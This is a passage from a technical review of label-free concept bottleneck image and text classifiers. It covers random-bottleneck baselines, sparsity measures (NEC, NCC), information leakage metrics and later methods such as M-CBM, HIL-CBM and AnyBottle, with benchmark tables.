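where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most.

The proof uses the fact that putting weights $\tilde w$ on the scores $W_c z$ is the same as putting weights $W_c^\top \tilde w$ on the features. The final layer can therefore reproduce any classifier whose weight vector is a linear combination of the rows of $W_c$. The constant term corrects any difference in averages, so the remaining error is the variance of $(w - W_c^\top\tilde w)^\top z$. With the best choice of $\tilde w$, this is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared distance between $w$ and the nearest linear combination of the rows. The $k$ random rows span a uniformly random $k$-dimensional subspace, so on average a fraction $(d-k)/d$ of the squared length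 of $w$ lies outside it. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the rows span the whole space and the final layer can reproduce $f$ exactly.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds an LF-CBM for CUB with 208 concepts on a backbone with 512 features, so the factor $1-k/d$ is 0.59. If the features varied equally in all directions, a random layer of this size would miss 59% of the variance in a class score. LF-CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on 2,048 features, so the error bound is zero and a random layer of that size could preserve all the variance in a class score.

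The theorem is about the best possible final layer, which training may not find. It also assumes a dense final layer, in which every class may use all $k$ scores. LF-CBM's final layer is sparse, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

### Counting the concepts a class uses

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that comparisons between models should hold the number of concepts fixed. Their measure is the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class. With $C$ classes, and $\lVert W_F\rVert_0$ for the number of nonzero weights in the whole final layer,

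$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F\rVert_0}{C}.$$

In this invented final layer, the NEC is (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2:

| Class | Red head | Long beak | White breast | Forked tail | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Heron | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swallow | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 |

To reach a target NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the final layer with a series of sparsity penalties, keep the version whose NEC is closest to the target, and delete the smallest weights until it matches exactly. ANEC-5 is the accuracy at an NEC of 5, few enough concepts for a person to check. ANEC-avg is the average accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

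The VLG-CBM paper compares VLG-CBM with LF-CBM, a random bottleneck, and two models that require a CLIP backbone, LaBo and LM4CV. LaBo uses CLIP to directly score a large set of concepts generated by a language model. LM4CV, by Yan and colleagues, finds a short list of concepts. Each table cell gives ANEC-5, then ANEC-avg, in per cent. The last two rows use a network trained on ImageNet and a network trained on CUB.

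| Dataset and backbone | Random | LM4CV | LaBo | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 / 77.45 | 53.72 / 69.02 | 78.69 / 82.05 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 88.55 / 88.63 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 / 47.21 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 65.73 / 66.48 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 / 39.63 | 3.77 / 26.65 | 24.27 / 45.53 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37 / 40.13 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 60.38 / 66.03 |
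| ImageNet, own network | 41.49 / 61.97 | – | – | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |
| CUB, own network | 68.91 / 73.44 | – | – | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |

VLG-CBM is the most accurate in every row, and it loses little accuracy when each class has only five concepts. On ImageNet it beats the original LF-CBM (71.95%) with about a sixth of the weights. LM4CV does worse than random because its final layer is dense, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only with five concepts in total, which all 200 bird species have to share.

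Srivastava and colleagues also tested explanations that list only the top five concepts. On CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, 49.21% for LF-CBM, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV. These results are a good reason to distrust a top-five explanation from a model that uses many more concepts. They aren't a fair comparison of the methods, though, because VLG-CBM had been trained at an NEC of 5 and had almost nothing left to delete, while the other models had no such limit.

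### Does a low NEC keep leakage out?

The case for ANEC-5 as a measure of meaning rests on two claims. The first, which the theorem and the results with random words both support, is that accuracy with many concepts is poor evidence of meaning because random units can match it. The second is that random units do badly when each class has few concepts, so little information can leak and high accuracy must come from what the units mean.

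The table contradicts the second claim on CUB. With the network trained on birds, the random bottleneck reaches 68.91% at an NEC of 5, well above LF-CBM's 53.51% and only seven points below VLG-CBM. Concepts with no meaning can therefore achieve most of VLG-CBM's accuracy there. With CLIP as the backbone, the random bottleneck reaches only 25.37%, probably because a network trained to tell these 200 species apart already separates them in its features, so a few random mixtures of those features are enough to classify most images correctly.

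The theorem does not rule out leakage here. Five random directions in a 512-dimensional space would capture about 1% of a classifier's weights, but the sparse final layer can use the five most useful of the 512 random units for each species. NEC also counts weights without measuring how much information each score carries. In the extreme case, a unit that detects one species allows perfect recognition of that species with a single weight, whatever the unit is called.

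### Random words in VLG-CBM

VLG-CBM checks each image only for the concepts listed for its class, which makes concept units that act as class detectors likely. If a concept is listed for only one species, its label is 0 for every other species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to species, and ran VLG-CBM's official code. Because the phrases included the word "bird", the detector sometimes drew a box. With these phrases, the model came close to the accuracy of the unmodified network while using only one or two concepts per decision, about the same result as with the real concepts. VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB, even at a very low NEC, is therefore not evidence that its concepts mean anything.

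This doesn't prove that every unit in the ordinary VLG-CBM is a species detector, because several species can share a concept like "black wings", and the unit then has to respond to all of them. But a unit's top five images aren't enough to tell whether it detects red heads or red-headed woodpeckers, since all five would show red heads either way.

De Santis and colleagues then had the detector check every image for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially with both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better when decisions used few concepts. With about five concepts per decision, this class-agnostic version scored 69.12%, compared with 58.08% for LF-CBM and 76.67% for the unmodified network. So the detector's labels may still be better than CLIP's scores, but VLG-CBM needed the class-conditioning to keep nearly all of the unmodified network's accuracy on CUB.

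The class-agnostic version's units predicted the detector's labels on test images with an average ROC area of only 0.62, not far above guessing. In one sample explanation of a great grey shrike, the four largest reasons were all negative, including "NOT red shoulders" and "NOT large black spider". VLG-CBM's scarcity of "NOT" reasons may therefore be partly due to class-conditioning, though one example is weak evidence. De Santis and colleagues also estimate that checking every concept on ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

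### Counting concepts per decision

These experiments measure concepts per decision with the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). De Santis and colleagues introduced NCC because NEC limits the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the entire model. But one class can include very different pictures that need different concepts, such as a peeled pineapple and a field of pineapples.

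NCC counts contributions to a decision instead of weights. For each image and class, take the absolute size of each contribution (score times weight) and sort them so that $u_{(1)} \ge u_{(2)} \ge \dots$. Then find the smallest number $m$ for which

$$\sum_{s=1}^{m} u_{(s)} \;\ge\; \tau \sum_{s=1}^{k} u_{(s)}.$$

$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau$ is the average of $m$ over all images and classes, and De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. For example, contributions of 2.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 add up to 3.0, so the threshold is 2.85. The top two add up to 2.8 and the top three to 2.9, so $m$ is 3, although the class has five nonzero weights. When $\tau$ is 1, NCC equals NEC, provided no score is exactly zero.

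On a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, used 29 concepts at an NEC of 5 and 47 at an NCC of 5. NCC is therefore the more flexible limit, but it does not remove leakage. At an NCC of 10 or more, M-CBM was about as accurate with random words as with real concepts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

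### Why another test found almost no leakage on CUB

Debole and colleagues measured leakage differently and gave VLG-CBM a nearly perfect score on CUB. Their measure uses human labels. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then train one linear classifier on the human labels of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the model's scores predict the class better than the true labels do, the scores must contain something extra. With $F_1$ as the measure of class accuracy,

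$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\big),$$

where $Z$ scales the result so that its maximum is 1. Lower is better.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

VLG-CBM's low leakage score on Shapes3d (0.06) is weak evidence in its favor, because the model barely predicts the class there. It leaks heavily on CelebA, where its scores for features that should have little to do with gender predict gender very well.

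The two tests used different concepts, which may explain why the 0.02 on CUB seems to contradict the random-word experiment. Debole and colleagues gave every model the same 112 human-made attributes, most of which apply to many species. Even with class-conditioned annotation, a "black wing" unit would learn to recognise all the species with black wings. The human labels mark the same species, because every bird of a species gets the same labels. According to Debole and colleagues, VLG-CBM's own list for CUB has 723 concepts, so many more of them could belong to only one or two species.

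The measure also has little room to detect leakage on CUB. When $\ell$ is small, a linear classifier can hardly separate 200 species with either set of inputs. When $\ell$ is large, the human labels identify the species almost perfectly (Park and colleagues' model reached 99.8% with true concept values), so no model can do much better. The problem is clearest with LF-CBM, whose units on CUB were no better than guessing. Its ability to recognise species therefore can't have come from the concepts' meaning, yet its leakage score is 0.01.

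### Measuring leakage as information

Other researchers define leakage with information theory. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use the conditional mutual information

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c),$$

where $y$ is the class, $c$ the true concepts and $\hat c$ the model's scores. $H(y\mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains when the true concepts are known, and the formula gives the amount by which the model's scores reduce it. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and compare their losses.

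They tested this mainly on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell when the leakage did, but some were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. The measure would also be close to zero on CUB, because the true attributes leave almost no uncertainty about the species. Like LEAK, it needs human concept labels, which users of label-free models usually don't have.

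*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage between concepts, which occurs when, for example, the "red head" score also contains information about the beak. Each unit can then be checked separately. A unit leaks class information if its score contains more information about the class than the true concept label does, as when the "red head" unit gives woodpeckers a score of 3 and other red-headed birds a score of 2.

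### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept lists are usually incomplete. If no concept on the list separates two species, a model without leakage has to confuse them, and few people would use a model that gives up that much accuracy. The aim should therefore be "benign" leakage. This requires splitting each concept's representation $\hat C_j$ into a part $\bar C_j$, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_j$. With $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the class, $R$ for all the remainders and the subscript $-j$ for all concepts except $j$, the two conditions are

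$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_j\mid R_j,\hat C_{-j})\approx I(Y;C_j\mid C_{-j}).$$

Sufficiency means that the remainder holds everything useful in the image that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that the information a concept gives about the class stays in the part a person can correct.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong class after every concept has been set to its true value. In one test on CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.31% accuracy, against 47.61% for a model with minimal leakage. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate. On average, 4.31 of the first model's five largest weights for each class were also among the five largest in the minimal-leakage model, compared with 2.01 without the penalty.

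The two conditions are too weak. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The final layer may have learned to combine a mistaken concept score with the leaked information, and correcting only the score can upset that combination. The training penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because it covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, and people usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues add a second penalty for any correction that makes the prediction worse, which substantially reduces the harm.

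This defence of leakage relies on a separate remainder, which neither LF-CBM nor VLG-CBM has. Each concept has a single score, which combines the concept with any leaked information. Changing the "red head" score on our woodpecker from 3 to 2, the typical score for red-headed birds, keeps the head red in the explanation but removes the leaked information about the species.

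## How others have used, extended and replaced the methods

Like LF-CBM, many concept bottleneck models now use a language model to write the concepts and a vision-language model to find them in images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred papers on concept bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Its table lists 18 models with this combination, including LF-CBM. VLG-CBM also has this combination but is not counted among the 18, because the survey lists its concepts as coming from a vision-language model, although a language model writes them.

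Knab and colleagues distinguish two steps, choosing the concepts and connecting each one to patterns in the data. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM are "top-down" methods, which start with concept names and then train units to detect them. "Bottom-up" methods find patterns that a network already uses and then name them. Later researchers have changed one or both steps.

### Concept bottlenecks for language

More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images. Weng's group adapted its method to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). The resulting models, called CB-LLMs, classify texts as accurately as an ordinary language model, work on datasets of over 500,000 texts, and can also generate text. A language model writes the concepts but is not queried again to label the texts.

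Cha and Luong (2025) describe the training steps for classification in *Improving Accessibility of Concept Bottleneck Layers for Scalable, Accurate, Interpretable Models*, a student project that Weng mentored. A sentence-embedding model turns each text $x$ and each concept $c_i$ into vectors $E(x)$ and $E(c_i)$, and their dot product replaces the CLIP score. Training adjusts the language model as well as the concept layer to match these scores, whereas LF-CBM leaves its backbone unchanged. Negative concept scores become zero before the final layer, so a missing concept can't appear as one of the "NOT" reasons common in LF-CBM's explanations.

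An optional step corrects the scores using the true class of each training text. Each concept belongs to one class, and the step sets a concept's score to zero if the score is negative or the text belongs to a different class. This resembles VLG-CBM's class-conditioned annotation and probably carries the same risk of leakage. For example, if "generous portions" belongs to the class of positive restaurant reviews, a negative review that praises the portions gets a 0 for that concept, and the unit learns something closer to "positive review".

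*Concept Layers* (2025) raises other objections to CB-LLMs: they still depend on a separate language model for their concepts, each one serves a single task, and the bottleneck is only at the last layer.

Kulkarni and colleagues, also from Weng's group, built a concept bottleneck for image generators in 2025. Knab and colleagues count it among the few generative models in a field mostly concerned with classification.

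### Chest X-rays with a medical CLIP

Oikarinen and colleagues advised against LF-CBM for specialised data with concept labels, partly because CLIP encodes little about medical images. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) kept the method but replaced CLIP with CXR-CLIP, a version trained on medical images. The chest X-rays in their dataset were labelled only for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung).

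GPT-4o generated the concepts. Filters similar to LF-CBM's then removed concepts that had long names, were near-duplicates or matched no training image well. CXR-CLIP scored every image for every remaining concept, and a clustering algorithm divided each concept's scores into "present" and "absent". An ordinary CBM trained on these labels detected pneumothorax with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a standard network.

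De Felice and colleagues' own model reached 80.5%. It arranges the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, because an ordinary CBM treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. If a model lists both "smoker" and "cough" as reasons for lung cancer, a reader might conclude that treating the cough lowers the risk. In the new model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes $\mathrm{PA}_i$,

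$$V_i = \sum_{j\in \mathrm{PA}_i} \theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j,$$

where another network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ from the image $x$. An algorithm proposes the graph from the data, and a language model with access to retrieved documents settles the links whose direction the data leave open.

Because the weights depend on the image, they can carry information that the concepts lack. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function of the image, whatever the graph. The 80.5% is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right, and the ordinary CBM's 76.6% better reflects what the label-free recipe achieves here. A medical CLIP makes the recipe usable on X-rays, but the dataset has no human labels for the concepts, so how faithfully the units represent them is unknown.

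### Two levels of concepts

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps nearly all of LF-CBM and adds a second level. Its model, HIL-CBM, predicts a broad class such as "dog" from general concepts and a narrow class such as "Tibetan mastiff" from specific ones. GPT-4 grouped ImageNet's thousand classes into 61 broad ones and wrote concepts for them. Both concept layers learn from CLIP using the cos cubed measure.

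Two extra penalties connect the levels. A visual penalty encourages both concept layers to use the same region of the image. A semantic penalty, applied while the two final layers train together, discourages contradictory predictions, such as "golden retriever" with "cat". On ImageNet, HIL-CBM classified 75.54% of images correctly at the narrow level, close to the standard network's 76.13%.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
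|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 71.95 |
| LF-CBM with as many concepts as HIL-CBM | 72.09 |
| HIL-CBM without either penalty or joint training | 72.03 |
| HIL-CBM with the visual penalty only | 72.74 |
| HIL-CBM with the semantic penalty only | 74.90 |
| HIL-CBM | 75.54 |

Xie and colleagues credit the hierarchy for the improvement, but having two levels adds almost nothing until the final layers train together. Joint training updates only the nonzero weights, and its formula omits the elastic net penalty that had been shrinking them. Some of the gain may therefore come from refitting these weights, which might also help an ordinary LF-CBM.

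HIL-CBM's two levels still contradict each other on about 16% of ImageNet images. When they agree, people seem to like the explanations. Fifty raters scored how well explanations for 35 images helped them understand the classification, and on a five-point scale HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 and LF-CBM averaged 2.85. Like the VLG-CBM user study, this one measures how plausible people find the explanations.

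### Replacing CLIP and the trained final layer

A concept layer trained to match CLIP's scores can pick up CLIP's mistakes. Sammani and colleagues avoid this with U-F²-CBM, which converts an existing image classifier into a concept bottleneck model using only its class names and an ordinary text encoder. They train a small network to map the classifier's features into the text encoder's space, using the classifier's probabilities as the training target, so they need no image labels. If the classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a goldfish, the mapped vector $\tilde f$ should be much closer to the text vector for "an image of a goldfish" than to the vectors for other classes.

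The concept scores are the similarities between $\tilde f$ and the text vectors of the concepts, which form the rows of a matrix $C$. The final weights are the similarities between those concepts and the class names, whose vectors form the rows of $U$. The class scores are therefore

$$(\tilde f\, C^\top)(C\,U^\top) = \tilde f\,(C^\top C)\,U^\top,$$

and the final layer needs no training. A user can also replace the concept list without retraining anything.

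Sammani and colleagues tested U-F²-CBM on ImageNet with 20,000 common English words as concepts. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, it reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for LF-CBM on CLIP's version of that network. The comparison is uneven because the backbones differ and almost every class in U-F²-CBM can draw on all 20,000 concepts. LF-CBM's original paper reports 74.09% on an ImageNet-trained network with a dense final layer, so U-F²-CBM has no clear advantage in accuracy. But it doesn't need CLIP and works with many kinds of classifier. Sammani and colleagues converted 40, and the best reached 86.4%.

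Like a random bottleneck, this model could work with meaningless concepts. If $C^\top C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the concepts don't affect the predictions, which are the same as those of the mapped classifier (75.80% accuracy for this ResNet-50). Twenty thousand random directions would nearly meet this condition and would probably give more accurate predictions than the real words.

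The concept scores may also depend more on the predicted class than on visible features. Training never connects the word "fins" with pictures of fins. The text encoder places "fins" near "goldfish", so a goldfish photographed with its fins out of view could still score high for "fins". The mapped features seem to contain some information beyond the class names, because Sammani and colleagues used them to guide a language model in captioning photographs. The ResNet-50 version scored 15.9 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, while an earlier method using CLIP scored 14.6.

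### Taking concepts from the network itself

A language model can suggest concepts that are invisible in the images or that the backbone can't distinguish. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch". Their M-CBM works bottom-up and takes its concepts from the backbone with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a feature vector $a$ as a longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list:

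$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a-b_D)+b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, which favours accurate reconstructions that use few active entries. Ideally, each entry then responds to one recognisable pattern, such as a striped wing.

GPT-4.1 names each of the autoencoder's entries after comparing ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second ten closely resemble the first ten, which helps GPT-4.1 distinguish fine details. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, as showing the concept or not. A name is only a hypothesis about what an entry detects, so De Santis and colleagues train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the entries directly.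 The training ignores unlabelled images, whereas VLG-CBM gives a 0 to concepts it never checked.

The table gives accuracy in per cent when an average of five concepts accounts for 95% of each class score (an NCC of 5).

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
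| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

M-CBM leads LF-CBM by ten points on ImageNet when explanations are short (an NCC of 5), but by 4.6 points (73.64% against 69.08%) when averaged over NCCs from 5 to 30. The result at 5 matters more in practice because short explanations are the ones people can check.

M-CBM's units also predict their own labels better, with an average ROC area of 0.90 on CUB, compared with 0.62 for class-agnostic VLG-CBM. This comparison favours M-CBM, because half of its labelled images strongly activated the autoencoder's entry, which makes them easier to separate from the rest. The labels also come from GPT-4.1, so the score measures agreement with that model, not people.

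Labelling costs $0.14 per concept and naming costs $0.02, so the 278 concepts for CUB cost about $44 and the 2,648 for ImageNet about $424. People still have to check that the autoencoder's patterns are interpretable and that the labels are good. In the skin-lesion model, for example, GPT-4.1 named some concepts after skin tone, probably because the highlighting had altered the images.

Machine labels like these vary in reliability. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) measures the uncertainty of each concept label from a language model, with guarantees that hold for any data distribution, and accounts for that uncertainty in training. This could complement methods such as VH-CBM, which uses uncertainty to decide what people should label.

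### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of patterns, far more than a person can review. *AnyBottle* selects a small set of them. It trains an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", on the same backbone and adds concepts to the bottleneck one at a time until the bottleneck imitates the teacher well. In each round, it finds the images where the two differ most, then the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck. The patterns active in those regions become candidates for the next concept.

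If $R$ holds the part of the teacher's outputs that the chosen concepts can't yet explain, and $c_j$ holds candidate $j$'s scores on all the images, the program adds the candidate with the highest

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R\rVert_2}{\lVert c_j\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator is large when the candidate's scores align with the unexplained part, and the denominator prevents a candidate from being selected merely because its scores are large. In one run, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

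The final layer then trains on the first few concepts in the list, and the number varies at random so that the layer can make a prediction from any number of them. The program can stop as soon as its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the autoencoder's active patterns. It used fewer concepts than LF-CBM and three other methods on all but one dataset, and its accuracy was usually within two percentage points of its teacher's. Skin lesions were harder, and AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy on them. The largest image dataset had 102 classes, so AnyBottle's performance on all of ImageNet is unknown.

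AnyBottle names its concepts last, using an automated system that can edit or generate images to test what a pattern responds to. With only a few dozen concepts, a person can check the names too. But AnyBottle uses the autoencoder's patterns directly, without M-CBM's extra training on labels, so a wrong name remains unless someone notices it. The selection also carries over the teacher's reliance on misleading cues. If the teacher recognises woodpeckers by tree trunks, a trunk pattern scores well.

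### Use outside research

The papers discussed here test their methods on research datasets, and none reports a deployed system. Cha and Luong's program for building CB-LLMs without writing code comes closest to a product. They describe it as production-ready but report no users. The program shows each concept's score and contribution. A user can delete a concept that looks biased, which sets the concept's final-layer weights to zero for every class. If the same information leaks through other units, the bias can remain even though the concept no longer appears in the explanations.
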